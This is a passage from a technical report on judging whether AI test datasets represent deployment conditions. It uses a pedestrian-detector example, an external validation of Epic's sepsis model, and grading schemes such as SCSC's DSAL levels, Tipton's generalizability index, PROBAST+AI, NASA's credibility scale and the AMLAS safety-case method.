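3. **Look at what is missing.** The reviewer opens the excluded files as well, and searches for the same people or scenes in the training and test sets.
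4. **Recompute.** From the raw files, the reviewer repeats the counts by condition, the total variation distance of 0.30 and the reweighted miss rate of 3.8%.
5. **Take a fresh sample.** The reviewer draws encounters at random from cars in use and compares their conditions with the reference distribution.

For the fourth step, the reviewer needs the model, the code and the settings as well as the data. Some models give slightly different answers each time they run. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests that providers might have to supply random seeds and declare which components vary, so that a laboratory knows how much variation to expect.

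The last step can take little work. Suppose the manufacturer had claimed that only 10% of encounters happen at night. Among 200 random encounters, a reviewer would expect 20 at night if the claim were true and 80 if the real share were 40%, so the two would be easy to tell apart. The reviewer would learn much less about the miss rate from the same 200 encounters. A rate of 1.7% would produce three or four misses and a rate of 3.8% seven or eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

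Outsiders can do some of this checking without permission if the data are public. Researchers used only the images in LARD and the positions recorded with them to find that more than a third of the training images lay outside the landing cone.

A review has little force if nobody can refuse the product. EASA can withhold approval from an aircraft system. Under the AI Act, outside assessors can refuse a certificate, but many providers never need one. The Act provides for outside assessors in only one of its listed uses, biometrics, and providers of systems for the other uses assess themselves. The 2026 regulation also confirms that manufacturers of products with high-risk components may rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessor, where the law for that product allows it. When no outside assessor is involved, someone inside the company needs the authority to stop a release.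 Otherwise the first outsider able to object may be a customer, or an authority investigating after the sale.

### What a hospital found when it tested a sepsis model

Customers can find problems that a supplier's own tests miss. Epic, a large American maker of hospital record software, developed the sepsis warning model whose alerts rose during the pandemic. It used data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although little independent evidence about its accuracy was public.

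In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of the sepsis cases. It therefore missed two thirds of the cases, and seven out of eight alerts were false.

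Differences between the patients may explain only part of the gap, because the researchers also defined sepsis and its time of onset differently from Epic. To interpret Epic's figures, a hospital would have needed Epic's definitions and a description of the three health systems. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

The timing of the predictions also mattered. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found an AUC of 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions, the model did no better than chance. A test set with a representative mix of patients can still include predictions made too late to be useful.

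The model had poor accuracy at one hospital but was still useful at another. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in an emergency department in Cleveland, Ohio, where doctors and pharmacists received the alerts. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. The trial measured the alerts together with the staff's response to them, and in a different kind of department.

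Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, with different input variables and a different definition of onset, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before use. Local training should reduce the mismatch between the patients in Epic's training data and the hospital's own patients, but each hospital that does it then has its own model to test and dataset to document.

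### When the training data are closed to inspection

Many companies build products on a language model from another firm and never see its training data. The EU requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, has developed a method for grading these summaries on qualities such as clarity, completeness and correctness, and on whether readers can understand and act on them. Even an excellent summary does not settle whether the data are representative. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that checking this takes access to at least a subset of the data, which existing policy often does not require.

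A buyer could check how well a dataset covers common conditions by examining only a subset of it. With 400 documents drawn at random, the standard error of any share is at most 2.5 percentage points, so the buyer could estimate how much of the data is in Dutch or about medicine. The buyer or a neutral party has to control the draw, because a supplier could choose a flattering subset. The buyer would learn little from a sample of this size about topics that occur in one document out of 10,000.

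Without any access to the training data, the buyer can still test the finished product. It can measure performance in its own deployment, regardless of the model's training data, by testing a random sample of its users' requests against correct answers from its own experts. For rare and dangerous requests, the buyer needs extra test cases. It cannot check whether the training data covered these requests, so it has to rely on the tests alone.

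Hidden training data can also spoil the test. If the model saw the test questions during training, it may recall the answers. Suppose it had seen 30% of them and gets 99% of those right, but only 80% of the rest. Its score is then

0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 80% = 85.7%,

although it will get only about 80% of new questions right. A supplier could let buyers query whether particular examples were in the training data, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that verifying the replies would itself require access to the data. It is simpler to write new questions, keep them private, or use documents that date from after the model's training.

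EASA's guidance partly addresses data from outside sources by letting an applicant treat a later stage as the data's origin, if the applicant explains how the source was managed up to that point. The note covers datasets, and EASA does not extend it to models trained by someone else. A company that applied the same idea to such a model would document the model's version, the supplier's summary and its own fine-tuning data, and would list the original training data as a known gap.

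Contracts can narrow that gap. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Since the 2026 regulation, breaches of this duty can lead to fines. The agreement should also give the provider advance notice when a supplier plans to replace a model, and continued access to the old version while the provider repeats its tests, because the earlier results don't cover the new model.

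## How are graded ratings assigned, and what does a grade establish?

After checking a dataset, a reviewer often has to turn the findings into a grade that a manager or regulator can act on. There are two kinds of grade, which are easy to confuse. An assurance level is how much evidence and scrutiny a dataset needs, based on how bad a failure would be. A representativeness rating is how strong the evidence is that the dataset matches deployment conditions.

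The pedestrian detector's test set falls under a high assurance level because a misleading test result could lead to a death. Its representativeness rating is low because only 10% of its pedestrians appear at night, compared with 40% in deployment. A music service that tests its recommendations on a random sample of last month's listening needs little evidence, because a bad recommendation hurts nobody, but its dataset should get a high representativeness rating. If a supplier advertises "level 3 data", a buyer therefore needs to know whether the 3 is an assurance level or a representativeness rating.

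### Data Safety Assurance Levels

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network for safety engineers, researchers and regulators, has a scale of the first kind, with Data Safety Assurance Levels from DSAL0 to DSAL4. The latest edition of SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) requires developers who claim conformance to establish and justify these levels, carry them through each stage of the design, and satisfy them.

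Developers rate the severity of the possible harm, then its likelihood, and read the level from a matrix. These steps and the tables below come from version 3.7, which SCSC published in February 2025. The 2026 edition (version 4.0) moved the advice on assigning levels to a separate volume and describes the process as substantially unchanged.

| Severity | Harm to people | High likelihood | Medium | Low |
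|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury to one or two people | DSAL1 | DSAL0 | DSAL0 |
| Moderate | Several minor injuries or one serious injury | DSAL2 | DSAL1 | DSAL0 |
| Significant | Many minor injuries or a few serious ones | DSAL3 | DSAL2 | DSAL1 |
| Major | A number of serious injuries or one death | DSAL4 | DSAL3 | DSAL2 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | DSAL4 | DSAL4 | DSAL3 |

Data have no failure rate like that of a valve, so engineers judge likelihood from five characteristics:

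- how directly an error in the data leads to an accident;
- how much the application depends on the data;
- how hard it is to guard against errors;
- how likely someone or something else is to detect an error in time;
- how hard it is to correct or work around an error.

Each characteristic gets a likelihood of high, medium or low, and the lowest of these becomes the overall likelihood. SCSC admits that this may seem counterintuitive. The reasoning is presumably that one good barrier can stop an accident even if every other characteristic is unfavourable. A developer can count only barriers that already exist, so a check that would be easy to add does not lower the likelihood until someone adds it.

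For the detector's test set, the severity is major because a missed pedestrian could die. The manufacturer relies completely on the test to decide whether to release the detector, and nobody else checks the data, so both of those characteristics are high. An error in the test set could cause a crash only indirectly, by leading the manufacturer to release a weak detector, so the first characteristic is medium. If no other barrier is in place, the overall likelihood is medium and the level is DSAL3.

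Other engineers could reasonably assign a different level. If they thought the path from test set to crash was long and indirect, they would rate the likelihood as low and assign DSAL2. If they imagined a car hitting a group of people, they would assign DSAL4.

The level then determines which techniques the guidance recommends. Developers look up the category of data (test data count as "verification" data) and the properties that matter for safety. The property closest to representativeness is "fidelity", meaning how well the data correspond to the real thing they model. These are some of the entries that apply to test data:

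| Technique | DSAL1 | DSAL2 | DSAL3 | DSAL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the data's context and suitability | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Generate test data informally, without review | Recommended | Recommended | – | – |
| Derive test data from real data | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Check data against physical measurements | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
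| Have a separate person or system check the data | – | – | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Analyse the test data statistically | – | – | Recommended | Highly recommended |

A dash means that the guidance neither recommends the technique nor advises against it. Informal test data have a dash at DSAL3 and DSAL4, so the guidance no longer recommends them at those levels but does not forbid them. The tables in version 3.7 have no entries for training data, although the guidance lists training data as a separate category.

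None of the entries sets a maximum distance between the test data and deployment. The manufacturer could follow every recommendation for DSAL3 and still have too few night images in its test set, because a team can derive data from real recordings, measure them, document them and have them checked without changing their proportions. One objective in the 2026 edition comes closer to representativeness. Under it, verification should include evidence from real use where available, and its usage scenarios should accurately reflect the system's intended use. "Should" means that a developer may depart from this for documented and approved reasons.

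### Levels in European aviation

Aviation has long set stricter requirements for software whose failure would have worse consequences. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, has five levels, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure would have no effect on safety). Level A has 71 objectives, level B has 69, level C has 62, level D has 26, and level E has none. Someone other than the developer must check 30 of the objectives at level A, 18 at level B, 5 at level C and 2 at level D, a steeper drop than in the total number of objectives.

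EASA's guidance on machine learning applies the same idea. Its chapter on proportionality adjusts the objectives, including those for data, to the risk of the application. For example, the guidance relaxes the rule on separate test sets for low-risk applications.

In aviation, the level comes from a safety assessment of the aircraft and its functions, and the data inherit it. SCSC instead lets developers assign a level directly to a dataset, then compare it with the level of the software that uses the data. Aviation also has rules that let two independent functions at a lower level replace one at a higher level. SCSC rejects such substitution for data because its method already accounts for a second source. A system with two independent sources of the same information depends less on each, which can lower the likelihood and therefore the level.

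In both schemes, a higher level calls for more work and more independent checking, but not for a stricter numerical limit on the mismatch with deployment. The collision-avoidance study by Stefani and colleagues comes closest to linking levels to numerical limits, because its rule lets the acceptable distance depend on how important a parameter is for safety.

### Tipton's generalizability index

The best-developed rating of how well a sample matches its target population comes from education research. Schools that agree to take part in an experiment may differ from those where officials want to use the results. Tipton (2021), in *The Generalizer*, explains that comparing the two groups one variable at a time gives a separate difference for each variable but no way to tell whether the sample is similar enough overall. Tipton's index, first published in 2014, combines these differences into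 a single number.

The analyst first fits a model that estimates, from a school's recorded characteristics, the probability that the school is in the sample. This probability is called the propensity score. The analyst then divides the scores into bins and finds the share of the population, w_p, and the share of the sample, w_s, in each bin. The index is the sum over all bins of

√(w_p × w_s).

It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport*, give four named bands for using the index in medicine, based on simulations:

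| Index | Band | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | Very high | Much like a random sample from the target population |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | High | Results generalise; reweighting adds little bias or imprecision |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Medium | Generalising is possible, with some bias and less precision |
| Below 0.5 | Low | Results do not generalise |

In a guide for education researchers, Tipton and Olsen (2022) use only the cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.5. They recommend no adjustment above about 0.9 and reweighting the sample between 0.5 and 0.9. Below 0.5, they recommend narrowing the target population or restricting conclusions to the sample.

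Narrowing the target can raise the index without any new data. If lighting is the only variable, a test set with only daytime images has an index of 0.77 against all driving and 1 against a design domain restricted to daylight. Tipton and Olsen tell researchers who narrow the target to also report the mismatch with the original target.

### PROBAST+AI

Reviewers of medical prediction models assign ratings by judgement instead of a formula. PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025, is a checklist with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. It covers four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), outcome, and analysis. Most of the questions concern the study's quality, but reviewers separately judge its applicability, which is whether the study fits the question they want to answer.

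Reviewers rate their concern about applicability as low, high or unclear in each of the first three domains. Overall concern is low if all three ratings are low, high if any is high, and unclear otherwise.

The rating depends on the intended use as well as the study. The University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model used patients in hospital wards. A reviewer choosing a model for similar wards could correctly rate concern about the participants as low, while a reviewer choosing one for an emergency department could correctly rate it as high.

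### NASA's credibility scale

NASA developed its standard for models and simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The standard includes a scale from 0 to 4 for judging how far decision-makers can rely on a simulation's results. The 2016 edition, NASA-STD-7009A, which NASA revised in 2024, uses this scale for eight factors, two of which directly concern data. "Data pedigree" covers the data used to build the model, and "input pedigree" applies nearly the same levels to the data put into it for a particular analysis. The table paraphrases the levels for data pedigree and for validation, which is the comparison of the model's results with reality.

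| Level | Data pedigree | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All data known and traceable to the real system, with acceptable accuracy, precision and uncertainty | Results agree with the real system over its full range of operation, in its real environment |
| 3 | All data known and traceable to an adequate reference; the important data have acceptable accuracy, precision and uncertainty | Key results agree with the real system in a representative environment |
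| 2 | Some data known and formally traceable, with estimated uncertainties | Key results agree with a sufficiently similar system |
| 1 | Some data known and informally traceable | The concept behind the model addresses the problem and agrees with available references |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

When this scale is applied to a learned system, a high pedigree score does not show that a dataset represents deployment conditions. The detector's images come from real cars on real roads, and the manufacturer can trace every one, so their pedigree could reach level 4 despite the shortage of night scenes. The validation factor is more useful for judging representativeness because its top two levels refer to the test environment.

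### Combining four scores into one

No common scale exists for rating how well an AI dataset represents deployment conditions. The scales above come from schools, medicine and spaceflight, and a 3 on one has no equivalent on the others. Developers who want a rating have to adapt one of them or write their own.

Here is a simple scale the detector's manufacturer could write:

- 4: measured against deployment, and a close match;
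- 3: measured, with small differences;
- 2: measured, with large differences, but some data for every known condition;
- 1: no data for at least one known condition;
- 0: not assessed.

Suppose a reviewer applies it before the lens change in October and rates four dimensions.

| Dimension | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 10% at night instead of 40%; no images of dusk | 1 |
| Equipment | Same camera, lens and software as the cars on sale | 4 |
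| Time | All images less than a year old (seasons count as conditions) | 4 |
| People | Ages and mobility aids close to those in a random sample from the road | 3 |

The average is 12 / 4 = 3 and the worst score is 1. If the company requires at least 3, the test set passes on the average but fails on the worst score.

The average lets a strength in one dimension compensate for a weakness in another. That makes no sense here, because having the right camera is no evidence of how the detector performs at dusk. Averaging also treats the steps between levels as equal. A second test set with no serious gap, scoring 3 in every dimension, would have the same average as this set. If the company had numbered the levels 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 instead, this set would average 10.5 and the second 9, so the set with the serious gap would score higher.

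Using the worst score as the overall score avoids both problems, which is why NASA's original 2008 edition took the lowest of its eight factor scores. In PROBAST+AI, one bad domain also determines the overall rating. SCSC's rule for likelihood instead uses the most favourable characteristic. That suits likelihood because one working barrier may be enough to prevent an accident. The worst score is better suited to judging whether a test represents deployment, because a test result carries over only if the test is similar to deployment in every respect that affects performance.

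However, the worst score does not distinguish a dataset with one gap from a dataset with four, so closing three of the four gaps does not improve the grade. A high grade also becomes harder to reach as a scheme adds dimensions. If a dataset has an independent 90% chance of reaching level 3 in each dimension, it has a 66% chance of reaching that level in all dimensions when there are four, and a 35% chance when there are ten. A developer could therefore improve the grade by assessing fewer dimensions. The worst score is still the safer rule for deciding whether to accept a dataset, provided that someone fixes the list of dimensions beforehand and publishes the individual scores.

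### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

The detector's test set shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of scale. If lighting is the only variable, its Tipton index is

√(0.6 × 0.9) + √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93.

This is in the top band, although the raw miss rate of 1.7% is less than half the true rate of 3.8%. On the collision-avoidance study's scale, which runs from Excellent to Fail, the same test set was Poor by one measure and Fail by the other.

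A third scale agrees with Tipton's. Lu and Chen (2025), in *How to Measure the Generalizability of Clinical Trials*, use the C-statistic, the AUC of a model that distinguishes members of the sample from the rest of the population. The detector's C-statistic is 0.65 (0.5 is chance), which falls in a band they call "outstanding generalizability". They describe the four bands of Tipton's index as possible rules of thumb and say researchers have not agreed on which index to use.

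Sample size is one reason for the contradiction. Tipton and Olsen chose a cut-off of 0.9 for studies of about 40 schools because a random sample of that size would have roughly that index when there are 20 variables. With 120 schools and the same 20 variables, the cut-off rises to 0.97. With ten variables, it is 0.94 for 40 schools and 0.98 for 120. In Lu and Chen's simulations with seven variables, the index of a random sample also rose with sample size, averaging 0.91 with 20 patients, 0.98 with 100, and more than 0.99 with 1,000.

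For one variable with two levels, the index is approximately 1 minus the chi-squared statistic divided by eight times the sample size. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians would therefore have an index above 0.9995 about 95% of the time. By that standard, an index of 0.93 is a very poor match. The test set reached the top band because the band's lower limit was meant for much smaller samples.

Small differences can also change a dataset's grade. *Application of Multiple Imputation When Using Propensity Score Methods to Generalize Clinical* (2022) filled in the missing values of one medical trial several times and calculated the index each time. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.80, at the border between medium and high. Any decision that changes at such a border depends on a cutoff set by convention.

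Developers can avoid much of this by deriving the threshold from the error they can tolerate. Suppose the detector's manufacturer will accept an error of at most 0.5 percentage points in the overall miss rate. The miss rates by day and at night differ by 7 points, so the total variation distance can be at most 0.5 / 7, or 0.07, and at least 33% of the test pedestrians must appear at night. If the manufacturer separates out unlit roads, where the detector misses 20%, the range of miss rates grows to 19 points and the limit that guarantees the same accuracy falls to 0.026. These limits apply to the raw average. The manufacturer needs rough miss rates for each condition to set them, but they are explicitly tied to the decision, unlike a borrowed band.

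### Does a poor rating mean a wrong result?

A large mismatch does not necessarily change a result. Ling and colleagues review ten trials of treatments for drug and alcohol problems, whose participants Susukida and colleagues compared with patients in ordinary American treatment centres. The participants differed greatly from those patients, with average propensity scores between 1.06 and 2.08 standard deviations apart.

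Susukida and colleagues then reweighted each trial to estimate the effect in ordinary patients. In four of the ten trials, the new estimate fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Five trials showed no significant effect before or after reweighting. The three trials that had originally shown a significant effect no longer did.

So a poor match was a good reason to doubt these results, but it did not show which of them would change. The comparison is also limited because nobody observed the true effects in ordinary patients. With populations this different, the reweighted estimates may be wrong, and reweighting often widens confidence intervals enough to make a real effect look statistically insignificant.

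A high rating also does not rule out important differences between the sample and the population. Tipton and Olsen advise researchers to treat the index as an upper limit on similarity in unrecorded characteristics. In their worked example, 40 of 110 eligible schools agreed to take part, and the index was 0.82. The schools that declined were more likely to be using one of two well-established reading programmes. The index did not include this difference, which could affect how much a new programme helps.

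### Do raters agree?

Measured agreement is poor for the medical checklist. Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues (2023) collected ratings from 139 systematic reviews that had used PROBAST, the 2019 version of the tool. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 for the tool's domains and from −0.14 to 0.49 for individual questions.

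These figures may understate how consistent the raters were, because most of the studies got the same bad rating. If two raters each rate 90% of studies "high risk", they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17. Even so, ratings with a kappa this low do little to separate the good studies from the bad. The figures also cover risk-of-bias ratings from the older tool, so they do not show how well raters agree on applicability in PROBAST+AI. No comparable measurement seems to exist for Data Safety Assurance Levels or NASA's data factors.

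Analysts who use the same formula can still disagree about which variables to include, how to model the propensity score and how to handle missing data. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) warns that a low index may reflect a badly specified model rather than a real difference between the populations.

Two raters can legitimately disagree about a dataset's applicability if they have different uses in mind. A fair test of agreement therefore gives them the same written description of deployment and the same record of the dataset. They should score the dataset separately and publish both sets of scores before discussing them.

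It also helps to check whether a disagreement affects the decision. Suppose a second rater gives the detector's test set 2 for people instead of 3. The average drops from 3 to 2.75, so the set now fails under the averaging rule, but the worst score is still 1. If the raters instead disagree about the weakest dimension, the worst score depends on which rating is used.

### What a single grade hides

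The most serious objection to a single grade is that it can hide a missing condition, and Tipton's index is an extreme case. If a dataset covers a share c of deployment in the right proportions and has no data on the rest, its index is √c, which is below 0.5 only when c is less than 25%. A dataset could therefore lack the conditions that make up 74% of deployment and still fall in the medium band, where generalising is supposed to be possible.

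Tipton's teaching examples show how this can happen with realistic samples. In the example population, 20% of schools are urban, 30% rural, 40% suburban and 10% in towns. The index values in the table come from applying the formula with location as the only variable.

| Sample of 40 schools (urban, rural, suburban, town) | Index | Band | Effect of reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 14, 13, 6 | 0.99 | Very high | Standard error about 2% larger |
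| 20, 2, 8, 10 | 0.88 | High | Standard error about 64% larger |
| 10, 0, 20, 10 | 0.83 | High | Impossible, because there are no rural schools |

The last two samples are in the same band, but one needs a correction with significant drawbacks and the other needs new data. A separate check for empty groups, like the one in the collision-avoidance study, would reveal this difference.

Tipton and Olsen also ask researchers to report the difference on each variable beside the index. They divide the difference between the sample and population means by the population's standard deviation and treat values above 0.25 as large. In their example with an index of 0.82, five of the 13 variables exceeded that limit. The largest difference, −0.50, was in the share of pupils who spoke a language other than English at home. For the detector, the difference in night share is

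(0.1 − 0.4) / √(0.4 × 0.6) = −0.61,

so this check flags the shortage of night images that the index of 0.93 hides.

Even a full list of differences would miss a shortage of rainy nights if rain and night each had the right share. The detector's rating is more useful if it includes the score for each dimension, the conditions with no data, and the target: "Conditions 1, equipment 4, time 4, people 3, against all driving in the city; no images of dusk." An engineer can see from this rating what data to collect next, which an overall grade of 1 or 3 would not show.

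## How does a rating support a safety case, and when does it lapse?

A good representativeness rating supports only one claim in a safety case, that test results are a fair guide to results in the stated use, so a system with a good rating can still be unsafe. Whoever approves the system needs to know how the decision depends on that claim and which changes after release would make it false.

### From test data to "safe enough"

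The argument for the pedestrian detector has three claims, and each needs the one below it:

- Cars with this detector are safe enough to drive in the city by day and at night.
- The detector misses fewer than 5% of the pedestrians that the cars encounter there.
- The test data, reweighted to 40% night, represent those encounters.

The 5% has to come from an analysis of the whole car. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an analysis for a camera that detects stop signs. Engineers derive an acceptable chance of missing any one sign from the number of signs a careful human driver might miss in 1,000 miles and the number of signs along the way. The camera records many frames of each sign, so the car has several chances to detect it, but it must do so early enough to brake. In the example, the detector has to find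 the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

Representative data can also count against a system. If the city required a miss rate below 2%, a more representative test set would only make it clearer that the detector fails.

### The data argument in AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues use the stop signs to explain AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers fill in a template argument with the details of their system. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram that shows each claim above the narrower claims and evidence that support it.

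In the data stage, engineers write requirements for the data and justify them. They then create three datasets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification, which other people collect and manage. Finally, they check the data against the requirements and fill in the template.

The top claim in this template is that the data are sufficient to develop and verify the model. It needs two supporting claims, that the requirements are the right ones and that the data meet them. The second supporting claim covers four properties.

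| Property | Meaning | Requirement for the stop-sign detector | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the operating environment and the equipment | Images like those from the car's camera; only signs found on UK roads | A different but comparable camera; images from Germany, so some signs had to go |
| Completeness | Every relevant condition appears for every class | Every possible combination of six features, such as rain, fog and glare | Too little heavy rain, so the team added synthetic images |
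| Accuracy | Errors in collection, processing and labelling stay within limits | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained labellers; checks on a random sample |
| Balance | Each class has enough examples | Equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | Too few wildlife warnings, so the team merged them into one class |

The completeness requirement is hard to meet because the six features have three or four levels each, which gives as many as 1,728 combinations for every type of sign.

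Representativeness is part of relevance, but neither relevance requirement in the example concerns how often each condition occurs. The pedestrian detector's manufacturer could therefore fill in much of the template using a test set with only 10% night images, because the images come from the right camera and have accurate labels.

Paterson and colleagues expect AMLAS verification data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, and AMLAS does not require the data to be balanced or complete. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a requirement such as "95% of frames" concerns a rate in deployment. A team that uses AMLAS to support such a rate should add a claim about how often each condition occurs in deployment, cite the source, and reweight the results to match.

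### Nine areas of confidence

An earlier list, from *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019), covers the training data in more detail. In conventional aircraft software, engineers break each requirement down until a programmer can turn it into code without guessing. In machine learning, nobody writes these most detailed requirements, and the training data take their place. Banks and Ashmore, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, therefore translated the qualities that DO-178C expects of detailed requirements into nine areas where developers need confidence in the data. The questions in the table apply these areas to the pedestrian detector.

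| Area | Question about the training data |
|---|---|
| Intent | Do the images show the task that the car has to perform? |
| Bias | Does something irrelevant go with the label, such as a street lamp beside every pedestrian? |
| Sufficiency | Are there enough images, with enough variety, in each condition? |
| Correctness | Are the files well formed and the labels true? |
| Normal and abnormal behaviour | Do some images come from a dirty lens or a failing sensor? |
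| Self-consistency | Do nearly identical scenes have the same label? |
| Standards | Do the data follow the standards that the project has adopted? |
| Target computer | Are the data compatible with the computer in the car? |
| Verifiability | Can someone check all this? |

Banks and Ashmore call the nine areas a bare minimum. Their example is a medium-sized uncrewed aircraft that must recognise when it has landed on a rough strip. A very smooth landing in the wet can produce almost the same sensor readings as flight, so two similar records may have different labels. The remedy may be another sensor rather than more data. They also expect the team to be unable to record landings in some weather, and suggest restricting flights until it has those data.

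### How weaknesses use up the permitted failure rate

Neither list shows how much a particular weakness in the data should affect the top claim. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) quantifies this. In its example, the chance that a component overlooks a stop sign without warning the car must be below 0.2%, at 99.99% confidence. If the test set has 100,000 representative, correctly labelled images, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs, or just under 0.15%. The margin between that rate and 0.2% covers sampling error.

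The researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering then drop the ideal assumptions and add safeguards one at a time. The last column shows the highest failure rate, including the sampling margin, that would still meet the target.

| Added at this step | Assumption | Permitted failure rate in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The car always stays in Germany, and the data are perfect | 0.20% |
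| Use outside the intended scope | 0.05% of cases, all of them failures | 0.15% |
| A monitor that detects failures | Catches at least 30% of them | 0.21% |
| A GPS check for leaving Germany | Catches 49.5% of out-of-scope cases | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels | 0.1% of labels, each hiding a failure | 0.15% |

Without the monitors, and with the car used only in Germany, the wrong labels alone would reduce the permitted number of misses from under 149 to under 64. Safeguards in the car can therefore make up for some weaknesses in the data, provided someone has measured how well they work.

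In this argument, the developer must justify the claim that the data are representative, but Kläs and colleagues do not quantify representativeness, and they leave biased and incomplete datasets to future work. For the pedestrian detector, the manufacturer can calculate a number from the results by condition. Suppose the manufacturer knew only that the detector missed 17 of 1,000 test pedestrians and that 100 of the 1,000 appeared at night. All 17 misses could then have happened at night, and the miss rate in use could be 0.4 × 17% = 6.8%, above the 5% target. With the separate counts of nine misses by day and eight at night, the estimate is 3.8%.

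### What a low rating should change

On the simple scale from 0 to 4, the detector's test set scored 1 for conditions because it has no images of dusk. Suppose that dusk accounts for 3% of encounters, and that the other 97% have a miss rate of 3.8%. If the detector missed every pedestrian at dusk, the overall rate would be

0.97 × 3.8% + 3% = 6.7%.

The claim of under 5% therefore has no support until the manufacturer does something about dusk. It has five options:

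- Narrow the permitted use, for example by keeping the cars parked at dusk instead of only switching off the detector.
- Collect more data. If the detector found all of 20 pedestrians at dusk, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate there would be 14%, and the overall figure would fall to 4.1%.
- Widen the error margin and claim a miss rate of under 7%, if the analysis of the whole car allows that.
- Add a monitor, such as a light sensor that makes the car slow down or hand over to a driver.
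- Refuse release, if none of the other options is possible in time.

Only twenty pedestrians are needed, so collecting more data is probably the best choice here. Collecting more data would be a poor choice for a condition that occurs once a year, because a restriction would limit deployment very little.

The test set also has too few pedestrians at night. The reweighted estimate of 3.8% has a standard error of 1.1 points, so its 95% upper bound is about 5.6%. Even without the gap at dusk, the test set does not establish a miss rate under 5%. With 500 pedestrians by day, 500 at night and the same miss rates, the standard error would be 0.55 points and the upper bound would be 4.7%.

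A company that chooses its response after seeing the rating will be tempted to pick the cheapest one. At a high assurance level, it should write down beforehand how it will respond to each finding, and let the dataset's independent reviewer hold it to that.

### How much night driving the claim allows

Even a well-supported claim holds only while people use the system in roughly the way the developer expected. If a share s of encounters happens at night, the detector's overall miss rate is

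(1 − s) × 1% + s × 8% = 1% + s × 7%.

The miss rate stays below 5% while the share s is below 4/7, or about 57%, and the present share is 40%. If a taxi company bought the cars for late shifts and the share rose to 70%, the miss rate would be 5.9%, even though the detector and its test data had not changed. The safety case should therefore state the limit on s, and someone has to measure the share.

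The 57% limit does not account for sampling error in the two miss rates. With 500 test pedestrians in each kind of light, the 95% upper bound on the overall miss rate reaches 5% at a night share of about 43%. With the original test set, it reaches 5% at about 34%, which is already below the present night share.

The claim also has to state the period it covers. If 30% of encounters happen at night in June and 60% in December, the miss rates are 3.1% and 5.2%. An average over the two months would meet the target, but pedestrians in December would face a higher risk than the case allows.

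Street lighting matters as well. The earlier night miss rates were 4% on lit streets and 20% on unlit roads. If 40% of encounters happen at night, the overall miss rate reaches 5% when night encounters on unlit roads make up 17.5% of all encounters. If that share rose further while the night share stayed at 40%, a monitor that tracked only the night share would not detect the change.

### Reliability weighted by condition

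Reliability engineers call the frequency of each kind of input in use the "operational profile", and they have long used it to test conventional software. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the idea to learned classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and compute

failure rate = sum over all cells of (share of use in the cell × failure rate in the cell).

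This is the 3.8% calculation when the only cells are "day" and "night". Dong and colleagues use cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. For a practice problem with points in a square, they used 62,500 cells. They estimated each cell's share from the dataset and tested the classifier on random points inside the cell. Images would need far too many cells, so the team compressed them to a few numbers and tested only a sample of small regions.

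The shares are right only if the dataset reflects actual use. The team acknowledges that it may not, because developers often collect balanced training data so that the model performs well on every class. They suggest reweighting the data, generating new data, or estimating the shares from live inputs and watching for sudden changes.

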